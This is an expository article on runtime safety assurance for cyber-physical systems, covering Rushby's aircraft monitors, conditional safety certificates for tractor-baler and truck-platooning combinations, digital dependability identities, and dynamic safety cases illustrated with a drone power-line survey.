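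The safeguard was itself based on the assumption that such a high roll rate meant bad data. This was reasonable in ordinary flight but false in an emergency, when the pilots most needed the displays. The NTSB wanted Airbus to change the software to prevent this reset during an upset, and asked the FAA to make sure airlines warned their pilots in the meantime.

Trusting the sensors can be dangerous too. In October 2008, a few months after Rushby presented his paper, a Qantas Airbus A330 received false readings from one of its three air data units. The ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) describes how the flight control computers responded by pitching the aircraft down.

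Rushby concluded that engineers should consider the whole aircraft when choosing a response. Resetting a display computer may seem sensible but endanger pilots who are trying to regain control. In the 777 case, he suggested switching the autopilot to another source of air data. A diagnosis only needs to be precise enough to choose a response. For a jet engine, there are only four options: do nothing, reduce power, shut it down or discharge its fire extinguisher.

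### Checks before deployment remain

Rushby proposed monitoring at run time mainly for conditions that designers hadn't anticipated, such as severe structural damage. Software that tries to control a damaged aircraft has to adapt, and nobody can test it against every possible kind of damage. He did not propose to replace pre-deployment checks, which he thought worked well enough that accidents were rare under the conditions designers had anticipated.

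Rushby's 2008 slides describe a modest and an ambitious version of the idea. In the modest version, software monitors the assumptions in the safety case and triggers a recovery when one fails. In the ambitious version, the software also works out the control actions, using mathematical methods that engineers use to verify software. He argues that this could be more credible than analysis at design time, because the software needs to consider only what could happen from the current situation, perhaps only a short way ahead.

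The ambitious version depends on accurate models. Before deployment, people would have to show that each model matched its component's behaviour and that the models together satisfied the safety claims. If a model were wrong, the software could choose dangerous actions that were provably safe under that model.

### Software that carries a model of itself

Engineers have long used models to design software. A model at runtime is a model that a system keeps of itself and uses while it operates. A change in the system updates the model, and a change to the model alters the system. In an operating theatre, for example, such a model might record which devices are connected. When a nurse plugs in another device, the software can use the updated model to work out how the equipment should behave.

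Researchers working on adaptive software developed the idea largely without safety certification in mind. Cheng, Eder and colleagues (2014) argue in *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* that some assurance tasks may have to take place at run time when a system changes itself. In *Runtime safety models in open systems of systems* (2009), Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp of the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE had already suggested equipping systems with models of their own safety.

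Trapp and Schneider examined the options more fully five years later in a survey, *Safety Assurance of Open Adaptive Systems* (2014). The survey considers systems that connect to others unknown at design time and change their own configuration. Examples are cars that communicate with each other and medical devices from different makers that work together in an operating theatre. An ordinary safety certificate covers only one configuration. In aviation, certifying even a small change can cost as much as the original certification, or more.

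One alternative is to analyse every possible adaptation in advance, but this is impossible if nobody knows what the system will connect to. Another is a "safety bag", a separate monitor that detects and handles dangerous failures however the system adapts. A perfect safety bag would remove the need to assure the adaptive part, but Trapp and Schneider judge that existing ones have very limited effectiveness.

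### Four kinds of safety model

Trapp and Schneider work backwards through the usual stages of safety engineering, from the final certificate to the initial hazard analysis, and consider moving each one to run time.

| What moves to run time | What the running system can do | What people still decide beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates | Check whether other systems meet its demands, and work out which safety guarantees it can give | The certificate's possible guarantees, and the argument and evidence behind them |
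| Safety cases | Check whether evidence still applies, repeat planned tests and switch to another line of argument | The safety goals and the design of the tests |
| Models for verification and validation | Create new tests and decide what counts as passing | The safety goals |
| Hazard analysis and risk assessment | Identify new hazards, reassess risks and set new safety goals | The methods the system uses to do this |

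Suppose a car follows another closely, using speed data that the car in front sends by radio. With a runtime certificate, the following car could check whether the car in front guarantees data that is accurate enough, and keep a larger distance if not. With a runtime safety case, it could detect that evidence from dry-road braking tests does not apply in the rain. It could then repeat a planned brake check, or rely on a different argument for a larger gap.

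If the car could also change its verification models, it could devise a new brake test for an unfamiliar surface. If it could analyse hazards, it might identify a danger its designers never considered and set itself a new safety goal. Each ability depends on those before it, because a new safety goal requires new tests, and their results must be added to the argument.

Certificates alone work only for situations that engineers have anticipated, while hazard analysis at run time could in principle handle entirely new ones. But Trapp and Schneider expected regulators to be less willing to accept a system as it became more complex and took over more decisions. This was an estimate, since there was no practical experience to test it against.

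Trapp and Schneider's survey found little to support the more ambitious options. Some groups had developed separate ways to repeat planned checks at run time, but these would be hard to combine. Trapp and Schneider place Rushby's work mainly in this category and adopt its central idea, while noting that it remained conceptual. For certificates, they had their own working approach, the conditional safety certificate (ConSert).

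Priesterjahn and colleagues came closest to hazard analysis at run time. Their method estimates the probability of hazards and the possible damage before allowing a system to reconfigure itself. Trapp and Schneider object that it omits the other safety work needed for certification. It also does not address dangers that arise between connected systems, such as several failing from a single cause.

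### Judgements that resist automation

A program can compare a risk with a limit, but people have to choose an acceptable limit and take responsibility for it. Identifying hazards is also hard to automate, because it means finding dangers that are missing from the existing models. Trapp and Schneider thought it very unlikely that regulators would soon accept a system that changed its own hazard analysis or devised its own tests.

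Judging whether an argument is convincing is also hard to automate. Goal Structuring Notation gives safety cases a formal layout, but the claims themselves are usually written in ordinary language. A program can trace a failed test to the claims it supports without being able to tell whether the remaining evidence is good enough. Trapp and Schneider suggest that experts write several versions of the argument in advance, so the system only has to choose between them.

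Combining safe components does not necessarily produce a safe system. Two programs may each meet the other's stated requirements and still interfere because they share a processor. Software can check for such interference at run time if an engineer has anticipated it and specified the check.

Trapp and Schneider expected systems that change their own safety requirements to arrive only in the long run. Their 2014 survey recommended beginning with certificates. Experts would assess each system before deployment, and when systems connected, they would check whether their certificates were compatible. Ten years later, in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) still counted safety assurance among the major engineering challenges for automated, cooperating systems.

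## Safety certificates that machines check when systems connect, 2010 to 2021

A farmer who buys a tractor from one company and a round baler from another ends up with a combined machine that neither company designed. The tractor pulls the baler, which picks up rows of cut hay and rolls them into bales. Tractor Implement Management (TIM) lets an implement control the tractor pulling it, so the baler can adjust the tractor's speed to suit the hay and stop the tractor when a bale is full. Each manufacturer can write a safety case for its own product, but nobody has written one for the pair. If the tractor lurches forward while someone is standing next to the baler, the cause could be in either machine.

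*WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021; first presented in 2015) describes TIM products that worked only in fixed pairs, because engineers from both manufacturers had to analyse each pair in advance. Analysing every combination soon becomes impractical, since fifty tractors, fifty implements and ten makes of operator terminal give 25,000 combinations, even without sensors from other suppliers. Some of the implements may not exist yet when the tractor leaves the factory.

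In 2010 Schneider and Trapp proposed dividing safety certification between people and machines. A conditional safety certificate (ConSert) is machine-readable and guarantees safety properties if other systems and the surroundings meet stated demands at run time. Experts approve each certificate in advance, and the connected machines work out which guarantees currently hold. Schneider set out the full method in a doctoral thesis, *Conditional safety certification for open adaptive systems* (2014), and found it feasible but identified limitations.

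### Guarantees, demands and evidence

A guarantee is a safety property that one system offers to others, such as "the tractor will not accelerate from standstill by itself". A demand is a safety property that one system needs from another. Runtime evidence is any other condition checked during operation, with a yes or no result. It might concern the health of a sensor, the temperature outside, or whether two supposedly independent sensors rely on the same component.

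A Boolean tree connects these parts using AND and OR. For example, a guarantee G might need demand D and at least one of two pieces of evidence, R₁ and R₂:

G = D AND (R₁ OR R₂)

In the kettle example, the assumption about the socket's earth connection would become a demand.

A ConSert usually contains several guarantees, ranked from best to worst, each with its own tree. The system offers the best one that currently holds. The lowest may have no conditions, so that a safe but very limited option is always available.

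Engineers write the trees while developing the safety case. For the baler, they begin with the hazards of the whole combination. *WP6*, a set of slides from the European research project EMC2, gives the example of the baler's rear gate opening unintentionally. The cause could be a failed sensor, a fault in either machine's control unit, or an unwarranted request from a third company's device. The baler's engineers deal with causes inside the baler in the usual way. For causes outside it, they can make the baler tolerate the failure or write a demand that the other system must meet.

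Each manufacturer needs to consider only the systems that its product interacts with directly. If the tractor relies on a satellite receiver, the tractor's ConSert lists the demands on the receiver, and the baler's engineers need only the tractor's guarantees. Someone must still be responsible for the whole combination, and Schneider and colleagues assume that the industry would assign this to the manufacturer of the application in control, in this case the baler's manufacturer.

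### A tractor, a baler and a failed sensor

The consequences of an unexpected start depend on who is nearby. In the baler example, Schneider and colleagues use the agricultural safety standard ISO 25119, which grades how rigorously engineers must prevent a failure. Near houses, bystanders might be at risk for 1–10% of the operating time, so preventing an unexpected start requires level d. In a remote field, they might be at risk for only 0.1–1% of the time, so the less demanding level c is enough.

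They therefore give the baler three guarantees. The table shows how these could work with a tractor that measures its movement using a wheel sensor and a radar. The sensors and the exact conditions are invented for illustration.

| Guarantee | Condition |
|---|---|
| Tractor T1: no unexpected start, level d | Wheel sensor works AND radar works |
| Tractor T2: no unexpected start, level c | Wheel sensor works OR radar works |
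| Baler B1: full automation anywhere | Tractor provides T1 |
| Baler B2: full automation in remote fields | Tractor provides T2 AND satellite position confirms a remote field |
| Baler B3: no automatic steering and no automatic start from standstill | None |

When the farmer connects the machines, the evaluation begins with the systems that depend on no others. The tractor checks its two sensors and finds that T1 holds. The baler receives this result, so B1 also holds and the farmer can use every function.

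If the radar fails, T1 becomes false, but T2 still holds because the wheel sensor works. In a remote field, the baler drops to B2 and keeps working as before. In a field beside a playground, B2 is false as well, so only B3 remains. The baler can no longer steer the tractor or start it moving, so the driver has to do both.

Much of the appeal of ConSerts is that they let a machine do more when conditions are good. An ordinary certificate would have to be written for the worst case, as if every field were next to a playground, and the farmer would lose functions that are safe in most places.

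But B2 now depends on the satellite position and the map. If a family has moved into a farmhouse that the map shows as derelict, the baler will apply the weaker requirement in the wrong place. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that this mechanism must itself be safe, and assume for the example that engineers can make it safe.

### What people certify and what software evaluates

Before a ConSert goes into use, safety experts or an independent body must review its argument by hand and be satisfied that each guarantee follows from its conditions, as they would for an ordinary certificate. The software on the machine only evaluates the tree and does not assess the argument.

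Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture*, part of a 2022 guide for practitioners, explains how to turn a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation into a ConSert. The top goal becomes a guarantee. Engineers write a demand where the argument relies on another system providing something, and runtime evidence where it relies on a fact that nobody can know until the system is operating. They join branches with AND if the argument needs all of them, or with OR if it needs at least one.

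When systems connect or change their configuration, the software checks whether their certificates are compatible. A guarantee must concern the same type of service as the demand, and its range of values must fit the demand. During operation, each system repeatedly collects its evidence, works out its current guarantees and sends them to the others. To avoid reacting to a single bad reading, the software takes a majority vote over recent samples. In the guide's sample code, a missing reading counts as a failed condition.

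The guide's main example is a robot arm that handles parts on a workbench while a person brings and collects boxes. A laser scanner monitors the area around the bench. The robot can move safely only if it can stop before anyone approaching reaches it. Its ConSert therefore requires a minimum warning time, which is longer at higher speeds.

The scanner's guarantee comes from a short calculation. It assumes that people approach at 1,600 millimetres per second. If the scanner monitors a zone S millimetres deep, the warning time in seconds is

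t = (S − S₀) / 1600

where S₀ is the distance used up before the scanner can give any warning. It includes how far a person walks while the scanner responds, plus allowances for measurement error, reflections and an outstretched arm.

Suppose the scanner takes 0.1 seconds to respond, in which time a person walks 160 millimetres, and the allowances total 1,180 millimetres. S₀ is then 1,340 millimetres. A zone of 2,140 millimetres leaves 800 millimetres, which the person takes 0.5 seconds to walk, so the warning time is 0.5 seconds. A separate certificate for the workspace subtracts the network delay, say 0.05 seconds, and passes on a guarantee of 0.45 seconds' warning. If the robot needs 0.7 seconds to stop from full speed and 0.4 seconds from reduced speed, it must run at reduced speed.

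The workspace certificate also requires a health and safety engineer to approve the installation, and this approval counts as runtime evidence. If somebody later moves a fence, the approval stays recorded as true until the engineer withdraws it.

Fraunhofer IESE's tool generates the monitoring program from the ConSert. The program has about 150 lines of fixed code and roughly ten more for each element, so a certificate with 30 elements would need about 450 lines, which a person can review. In 2022, the developers could not yet validate the next step, compiling the code into a form the machine can run.

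### Digital dependability identities and the DEIS project

A ConSert contains the conclusions of a safety argument but little of the analysis behind them. A company that builds a component into a larger product often needs that analysis too, and its suppliers may use different tools and methods. Schneider and colleagues write that a car company may have to assess more than a thousand variants of an engine and transmission control system in a year.

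The digital dependability identity (DDI) is a proposed machine-readable package of a component's safety and dependability models. It contains claims about what the component guarantees, the component's requirements for other systems, and evidence for the claims, such as hazard analyses and fault trees (diagrams of how smaller failures can combine to cause a larger one). The manufacturer issues the DDI with the component and maintains it throughout the component's life.

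A conventional safety case may refer to a fault tree only by document name. In a DDI, data links connect a claim to the relevant parts of the fault tree, so when an engineer changes a component, software can help find the claims that might be affected. Kelly and McDermid had noticed that dependencies between analyses could be missing from a safety case diagram. A DDI can record these dependencies if somebody enters the links.

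The European Union funded the DEIS project to develop the idea. Its researchers came from Fraunhofer IESE, the universities of Hull and York, and the engineering company AVL, among others. They created the Open Dependability Exchange (ODE) metamodel, which specifies what kinds of information a DDI can hold and how they can be linked. Companies can keep their own tools and convert the results to this common format. DEIS's *Engineering Framework for the Generation and Integration of Digital Dependability Identities* includes a way for suppliers to hide confidential design details and applies DDIs to a supplier and a main manufacturer working with the European Train Control System.

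According to *Development Framework for Longitudinal Automated Driving Functions with Off-board Information Integration* (2019), a DDI's internal logic may include fault trees, diagrams of a system's possible states, and Bayesian networks, which calculate how likely something is from related evidence. The paper's example is a DDI for a cloud service that helps a car take corners.

*DEIS* (2021), a paper about the project, argues that a DDI must be executable and accompany a system throughout its life, because nobody can foresee all the systems it will connect to. A machine needs only part of the DDI during operation, so engineers produce a smaller runtime version containing the guarantees, the demands, the rules connecting them and a list of what to monitor. ConSerts can provide these rules. Other software then matches guarantees to demands and supplies the evidence.

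The developers described ConSerts in 2015 as an "embryonic" form of DDI, because they covered only safety and were not yet mature. Seven years later, Fraunhofer IESE reported that ConSerts were still not fully integrated into the DDI framework and that work was continuing in a later project, SESAME.

DEIS had four industrial applications: a system for monitoring a driver's physical condition, a simulator for testing automated driving, a railway system with interchangeable components, and an app to help cancer specialists make decisions. *Dependability Engineering Innovation for CPS*, a summary in the European Commission's CORDIS research database, reports that the project met all its milestones by the end of 2019 and made the DDI technology freely available. It describes commercialising the results as "very challenging", partly because DDIs are a collection of methods and tools rather than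 one product. The summary counts papers and other outputs but gives no figures for how much DDIs improved safety or reduced engineering work.

### Two trucks in a platoon

The most detailed DEIS example is truck platooning, in which trucks drive close together to reduce air resistance and save fuel. *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities* (Reich, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) studies a platoon of two trucks. A person drives the leading truck, and software controls the speed of the one behind. The trucks may come from different manufacturers.

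The study begins by defining a safe distance, using a formula that the driving technology company Mobileye published in 2017:

d = v_F ρ + ½aρ² + (v_F + aρ)² / (2b_F) − v_L² / (2b_L)

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. Here v_F and v_L are the speeds of the follower and leader, and ρ is the follower's reaction time. The formula assumes that the follower accelerates at rate a until it reacts, then brakes at only b_F, while the leader brakes as hard as it can, at b_L. The first three terms add up to the follower's stopping distance, and the last term is the leader's.

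The hazard is that the actual gap becomes smaller than d. Reich and colleagues gave this hazard the highest risk rating in the car industry's safety standard and used fault trees to find errors that could cause it. For each quantity in the formula, engineers can either assume a worst case or measure the real value with a reliable monitor. The researchers suggest a fixed limit of 9.81 m/s² for the leader's braking, supported by an argument from physics, while speed is easier to measure.

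It is dangerous for the leader to report too high a speed, because it will then stop sooner than the follower's software expects. If the leader reports 80 km/h and brakes at 9.81 m/s², its calculated stopping distance is 25.2 metres. If its true speed could be 2 km/h lower, the follower should count on only 23.9 metres, and if it could be 4 km/h lower, on 22.7 metres. The gap must therefore be 1.2 or 2.5 metres longer, respectively, than with an exact speed.

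Reich and colleagues turned this analysis into a ConSert for each truck. The leader can measure its speed using its wheels or its engine. If both methods work, its ConSert guarantees that the speed it reports is at most 2 km/h too high. If only the engine method works, the limit is 4 km/h.

The follower guarantees safe driving at a short distance if the leader provides the 2 km/h guarantee, messages arrive in less than 300 milliseconds, and the follower's own speed measurement is healthy. If the leader provides only the 4 km/h guarantee but the other two conditions hold, the follower can still drive at a longer distance. Otherwise platooning is not allowed.

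If the leader's electronic stability system fails, the leader loses its wheel measurement and its guarantee weakens from 2 to 4 km/h. The follower must then leave a larger gap, but the trucks can stay in the platoon. The follower has overall responsibility for safety because it is the only truck that can make the platoon safe if the radio link fails.

When the failure occurs, the trucks are still at the shorter distance, and the follower needs time to drop back. The tree gives the new guarantee but doesn't show that this transition is safe. Engineers would have to address the transition elsewhere in the safety case, for example by including a margin in the original distance.

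Reich and colleagues conclude that their worked design suggests DDIs can connect established safety engineering with checks at run time. They report no road trials, so the study doesn't show how often the guarantees would change in real traffic or how much fuel the trucks would save. *A Runtime Safety Analysis Concept for Open Adaptive Systems* (Kabir, Sorokos and colleagues, 2019) also uses an abstract platooning example to illustrate a related method, which combines safety analysis from the design stage with evidence from operation to recommend what a system should do.

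German researchers worked on the same problem in CrESt, a government-funded project with 23 partners. *Dynamic Safety Certification for Collaborative Embedded Systems at Runtime* (Möhrle, 2020), presented at the project's closing event, describes two certification methods, one based on documents and the other on contracts between systems. ConSerts resemble the contract method because each guarantee in a ConSert depends on what another system provides.

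### Variants, vocabularies and trust

A ConSert can respond only to conditions that engineers have included in its tree. If a tractor starts to slide down a wet slope while all its sensors are working, and no condition covers slopes, the software still evaluates every guarantee as true. The method replaces one snapshot assumption with several, and the software chooses the one that fits, but it doesn't detect when a condition is missing. Later researchers built dynamic modular safety cases to let more of the argument change.

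In their 2024 overview, Schneider and colleagues accept this limit as a reasonable trade-off. ConSerts are fairly lightweight and close to traditional safety engineering, and a set of foreseen variants is already more flexible than a single fixed design. The simple logic also makes it easier to build the evaluation software to a high safety standard. They suggest that more powerful versions could calculate with probabilities. This would not reveal a missing hazard, but it would help with conditions such as the 300-millisecond limit for the trucks, where a delay of 299 milliseconds passes and 301 fails, although the risk is almost the same.

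ConSerts also need a shared vocabulary. If a tractor's guarantee is worded "no self-acceleration" and a baler's demand is worded "no unexpected start", the software will find no match, even if the engineers meant the same thing. That is inconvenient but safe. Two companies using the same term differently is more dangerous, because the software will then accept a guarantee that doesn't meet the demand. Fraunhofer IESE wants standards bodies to define the terms for each industry. But competing companies must first agree on them, and in 2024 Schneider and colleagues still described the lack of common formats as a significant obstacle.

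Even with a common vocabulary, a system has to trust what its partner declares. Rushby's proposal for components that publish models of their own behaviour already had this difficulty. The DDI's developers address it by having qualified people check each certificate before issue, and by including in the DDI a statement of how far others can trust the issuer. This protects against a careless or unqualified manufacturer, but offers less protection if a partner's sensor later gives plausible but false readings. A majority vote over recent samples removes brief errors but not consistent ones, so the certificate also needs to include independent measurements, as in the truck example.

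An older problem is that systems that are safe individually may be unsafe together. Schneider and colleagues propose that one system organise each cooperation and take responsibility for it while it lasts. That system's manufacturer analyses the hazards of the whole activity in advance and decides what to require of the other systems. This works for a baler, because its manufacturer knows in general terms which machines it might work with, but it is harder to apply when machines from different industries are connected for a purpose that no manufacturer has analysed.

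### What tractors check in practice

TIM has since become a commercial technology that works across brands, but it uses a simpler check than the one in the ConSert example. The Agricultural Industry Electronics Foundation (AEF) runs the certification scheme. According to AEF's *The implement controls the tractor (TIM)*, each product must pass a conformance test before it receives a digital certificate. When a farmer first connects two machines, they check each other's certificates and exchange a shared key. They check the key again whenever the farmer starts the combination, and TIM works only if this check succeeds.

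This solves part of the trust problem, because a machine can confirm that its partner is a tested product. But the certificate records a single result for the whole product. The scheme AEF describes has no ranked guarantees that drop to a lower level when a sensor fails, so each manufacturer has to handle such failures within its own machine. AEF also states that manufacturers alone are responsible for the safety of their products.

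AEF released the conformance test in December 2019, and five manufacturers passed it soon after, according to Precision Farming Dealer's *Introducing TIM*. Future Farming's *Growing number of brands get AEF TIM certification* (2020) reports that Italy's SDF had the first certified tractor and Germany's Krone the first certified implement. A certified baler could stop the tractor when a bale was full, open and close its rear gate, and vary the tractor's speed along an uneven row of hay. Legislation still prevented it from setting the tractor moving again, one of the functions the ConSert example was meant to make safe.

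ConSerts and DDIs themselves have had less commercial success. A German guideline on trustworthy autonomous systems, VDE-AR-E 2842-61, refers to DDIs. Fraunhofer IESE's *ConSerts* offers companies tools, software libraries and help with the method, but names no product that relies on it. The developers have applied ConSerts for more than ten years, mostly in research projects and demonstrations, and adoption in everyday products still appears limited as of 2026.

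## The 2015 proposal: identify, monitor, analyse, respond

Kelly and McDermid's method for repairing a safety argument can start only after somebody notices that a premise has failed. ConSerts detect such failures, but the argument behind their guarantees stays the same. In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai of NASA's Ames Research Center and Ibrahim Habli of the University of York proposed using operational data to change the argument itself. They named the result a dynamic safety case.

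The paper is four pages long and appeared at a software engineering conference in Florence. It aims to give engineers a step-by-step way to carry out through-life assurance, which means maintaining justified confidence in a system's safety from design until retirement. Earlier standards had called for this without explaining how to do it. The wider goal is proactive safety management, which is also the goal of the safety management systems that airlines already run. Habli (2015) described assessing and evolving the safety reasoning after deployment as well as during initial development in *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, a seminar at Mälardalen University in Sweden that June.

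Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, credit the 2015 paper with first suggesting a connection between monitoring and changes to the argument. That is a little generous, since a year earlier Trapp and Schneider's survey had described safety cases that switch between prepared lines of argument. But the 2015 paper covered the whole cycle, from finding a doubt to repairing the argument, and its response involved people as well as software.

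### Four principles

The proposal rests on continuity, proactivity, computability and updatability. Continuity means safety reasoning continues for as long as the system operates. Proactivity means looking for early signs of trouble and acting on them before an accident. Computability means software can calculate the current confidence in a claim from operational data. Updatability means engineers build the argument so that parts of it can change while the system is in service.

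Computability is probably the most demanding requirement. A program can't determine from the words "traffic in the area is light" which measurements would make the claim false. In their slides *Automated Assurance Cases*, Denney and Pai suggest attaching machine-readable information to the elements of an argument, so that software could trace the effects of a change, generate tasks for engineers and help to assess confidence. Somebody would still have to enter the information and decide what it means.

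### A survey flight in a quiet valley

The paper uses an aviation example, and one of its sample rules concerns air traffic density. The following invented case uses the same kind of assumption.

A company flies a small unmanned aircraft along a rural valley to inspect power lines. The main danger is a collision with a light aircraft. A ground crew watches a radar screen and orders the unmanned aircraft to descend when another aircraft comes near. The crew will occasionally notice an approaching aircraft too late, and the company's safety case must show that this happens no more than once in 200 flying hours.

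The argument has two branches. One is that traffic is light. A survey found an average of two aircraft an hour in the valley, and one in ten of them came close enough to require a descent. The other branch is that the crew is alert. In trials, it noticed all but one in fifty approaching aircraft in time. The expected rate of late sightings is therefore

2 × 1/10 × 1/50 = 0.004 per flying hour,

or one in 250 hours. This meets the limit with a modest margin, and the regulator approves the case.

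### Identify

Engineers first look for assurance deficits, which are gaps in knowledge that weaken confidence in a claim. They then map each deficit to an assurance variable, a measurable quantity of the system or its environment that represents the deficit.

In the valley, one deficit is that the traffic survey took place in February, and nobody knows how many people will fly there in July. The matching variable is the number of aircraft an hour, which the company's radar can count. A second deficit is that the crew knew it was being tested during the trials and may be less attentive in routine operation. The matching variable is the share of approaching aircraft that the crew notices in time, which an engineer can work out from the radar recordings.

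Some deficits have no obvious variable to monitor. For example, if the doubt is whether the company has thought of every hazard, it has nothing to count. Even when a variable exists, using it requires a further assumption. The radar count matches the actual traffic only if the radar detects every aircraft.

Engineers also need a way to search for deficits without relying on inspiration. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) describes a later method by Richard Hawkins and Philippa Ryan Conmy. Engineers search the argument for challenges that could arise during operation and link each one to the claim it casts doubt on. They then decide what counter-evidence would support the challenge and what event should trigger an alarm. This makes the search more systematic, although people still have to think of the challenges.

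### Monitor

Monitoring requires a threshold, which in this case can be calculated from the argument. Each aircraft in the valley has a 1 in 500 chance of causing a late sighting (1/10 × 1/50). The company allows one late sighting in 200 hours, so the argument holds for up to 500/200 = 2.5 aircraft an hour, as long as the 1/10 and 1/50 figures stay the same.

The company could monitor late sightings directly, but they are too rare to give much warning. If traffic rose to five aircraft an hour, the true rate would be one late sighting in 100 hours, twice the limit. After 100 hours, there would still be a more than one in three chance that none had occurred. Aircraft are much more common than late sightings, so an increase in traffic would show up sooner, which is the practical reason for monitoring a claim's assumptions as well as the claim itself.

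The company must also choose how long to count for. Suppose the monitor counts aircraft over the last 20 flying hours and sounds an alarm above 50. At two aircraft an hour, it should count about 40. But if aircraft arrive independently of each other, about one 20-hour period in twenty will exceed 50 by chance, even though the average hasn't changed. Counting over 200 hours, with an alarm above 500, would almost eliminate these false alarms but would detect real changes more slowly. If traffic jumped to five aircraft an hour, the 20-hour count would typically pass its threshold after three or four flying hours, and the 200-hour count after about 33.

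A monitor can also fail. A broken radar counts no aircraft, which looks the same as an empty sky. In a 2023 presentation on their later work, Denney and colleagues attach conditions to the evidence in an argument, and one example requires that a signal has arrived for the last three time steps. If the company added such a condition, a radar that stopped sending signals would count as missing evidence. In another example, the evidence for a machine-learned component depends on a monitor that checks whether the component's current inputs resemble its training data.

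### Analyse

In April a flying school opens at an airfield near the valley. Within a few weeks the radar is counting 100 aircraft in 20 flying hours, or five an hour. The analysis first compares this with the threshold of 50, and finds that the assumption about light traffic is false. It then works out what this does to the claims above. The expected rate of late sightings is now

5 × 1/10 × 1/50 = 0.01 per flying hour,

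or one in 100 hours. The claim about late sightings therefore fails, although the unmanned aircraft, the radar and the crew all work as well as they did in February.

A threshold gives only a yes or no answer. Averages of one and 2.4 aircraft an hour both pass, but the second leaves very little margin. Denney, Pai and Habli therefore wanted the analysis to update confidence too, so that confidence in a claim could fall before the claim failed. Monitors still typically report only whether a constraint has been violated, according to *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating the performance of machine-learning components.

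The 2023 slides show confidence with simple colours. Green means very high, orange means uncertain, and red means very low or none. Monitored data determine the colour of the evidence, and rules determine how those colours carry up the argument. A goal that needs all its sub-goals is green only if they are all green. One red sub-goal makes the goal red under the strict rule, while a more permissive rule makes it red only if at least one sub-goal is red and none is green.

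The choice of rule matters in the valley, where the traffic branch is now red and the crew branch is still green. The strict rule correctly makes the collision claim red. The permissive rule doesn't, and none of the other rules on the slides gives this combination a colour. Colours also hide trade-offs. The rate of late sightings is the product of three figures, so a sufficiently alert crew could make up for heavier traffic, but the colours don't show how alert the crew would have to be.

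Numbers can express such trade-offs, and researchers have since developed several ways to calculate them, but they can also mislead. In the doctoral dissertation *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Diemert (2026) warns that people mistake confidence for a failure rate. A confidence of 0.96 in a claim describes how strongly experts believe it, and doesn't mean that the system will fail 4 times in 100. It is also hard to know whether a small change matters. In Diemert's example, confidence rises from 0.87 to 0.89 after engineers improve a case, but there is no established way to tell whether the difference is meaningful.

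### Respond

The owner can respond by changing the system, the argument or both. The simplest response is to stop operating, and the company should probably do this first, since the flights no longer meet its own safety limit. But the power lines still need inspecting, so the company looks for a way to resume flights.

The company could leave the system alone and change only the argument. Suppose the recordings show that the school's pilots usually fly well above the power lines, so that only one aircraft in 25 comes close, instead of one in ten. The expected rate is then 5 × 1/25 × 1/50, which is again one in 250 hours. The old argument underestimated the traffic and overestimated the share that would come close, and the two errors cancel out. An engineer can replace both figures, provided the one-in-25 figure comes from enough flights. This is also the response most open to abuse, since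 the company could search its data for a more favourable number.

A better radar would change the system. If it reduced missed aircraft from one in 50 to one in 150, the expected rate would fall to one in 300 hours, even with five aircraft an hour. The company would also have to change the argument, because the old trials did not test the new radar. New trials would replace them, and the traffic threshold would rise from 2.5 to 7.5 aircraft an hour.

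The company might also fly only in the early morning, before the school opens. That would bring traffic back to about two an hour and restore most of the original argument, but the top claim would cover only early flights. As in Kelly and McDermid's process, each repair can raise new doubts, such as whether the crew is as alert at dawn. The company would then return to the first step with that doubt as a new deficit.

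### The five formal elements

Denney, Pai and Habli also set out what a formal version of this cycle would need. They name five elements.

| Element | What it does | In the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Argument structure | Records the claims, evidence and assumptions, and how they support each other | The collision claim and its two branches |
| Confidence structure | Records how much confidence each part of the argument deserves | High confidence in the crew, and less in the traffic survey |
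| Assurance variables | Stand for the assurance deficits | Aircraft per hour, and the share noticed in time |
| Monitors | Turn measurements into values that the argument can use | A count over the last 20 flying hours |
| Update rules | State what changes in the argument, or who must act, when a condition is met | If the count exceeds 50, withdraw the traffic branch |

The first element is an ordinary safety argument in a form that a computer can process. Confidence has its own structure because two arguments with the same shape can deserve very different amounts of trust. If a full year's survey replaced the February survey, the argument's diagram would look the same, but the traffic claim would be much more credible.

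Update rules are the most original part of the proposal. They act on the safety case, whereas Rushby's monitors would trigger a recovery in the system, such as switching to another sensor. The paper gives two examples of update rules.

In the first, the argument assumes that traffic density is below some limit. If monitoring shows that it isn't, the rule removes the branch that depends on this assumption. Software can do this by following the links from the assumption, without interpreting the claims.

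Removing a branch can mislead readers, however. In the valley, the collision claim needs both the branch about traffic and the one about the crew's alertness. If software deletes the traffic branch, a reader who never saw the old version might think the crew's alertness was the whole argument. The rule should also mark the collision claim as lacking support. If the two branches had been independent arguments for the claim, the remaining one might have been enough. Software can distinguish these cases only if the author has recorded whether the claim needs all its branches or just one.

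The second rule creates an urgent task for an engineer when confidence in part of the argument falls below a threshold. Suppose the share of aircraft that the crew notices in time starts to fall. This could be because of tired operators, new aircraft that are harder to see on the screen, or a few unlucky weeks. A program can't easily tell which, so the engineer investigates, and might compare the original trials with recent recordings.

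Together, the two rules leave to people the judgements that Trapp and Schneider had doubted software could make. But an urgent task helps only if someone is free to do it, and no one may be if the company's only safety engineer already has thirty others.

### Was the argument wrong from the start?

The traditional view holds that an argument that needs changing after approval was invalid to begin with. Whether that is right depends partly on what "invalid" means. To a logician, an argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true. The valley argument is still valid in this sense after the flying school's arrival, because late sightings will be rare enough if traffic stays below 2.5 aircraft an hour and the other figures hold. But the traffic premise, which was true in February, is now false.

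Safety engineers often use "valid" more broadly. Herd and Heinemann report that under UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, an argument is valid if evidence supports all its claims and the evidence itself is sound. By this definition, the valley argument was valid in March and invalid in May. An argument can become invalid even if nobody made a mistake when approving it.

In 2023, Denney and colleagues responded to the traditional view by pointing out that systems typically change in operation. According to their slides, operational data is used to confirm that the system is still at least as safe as when it was approved. If it is, the argument needs no revision, so a dynamic safety case doesn't have to change often.

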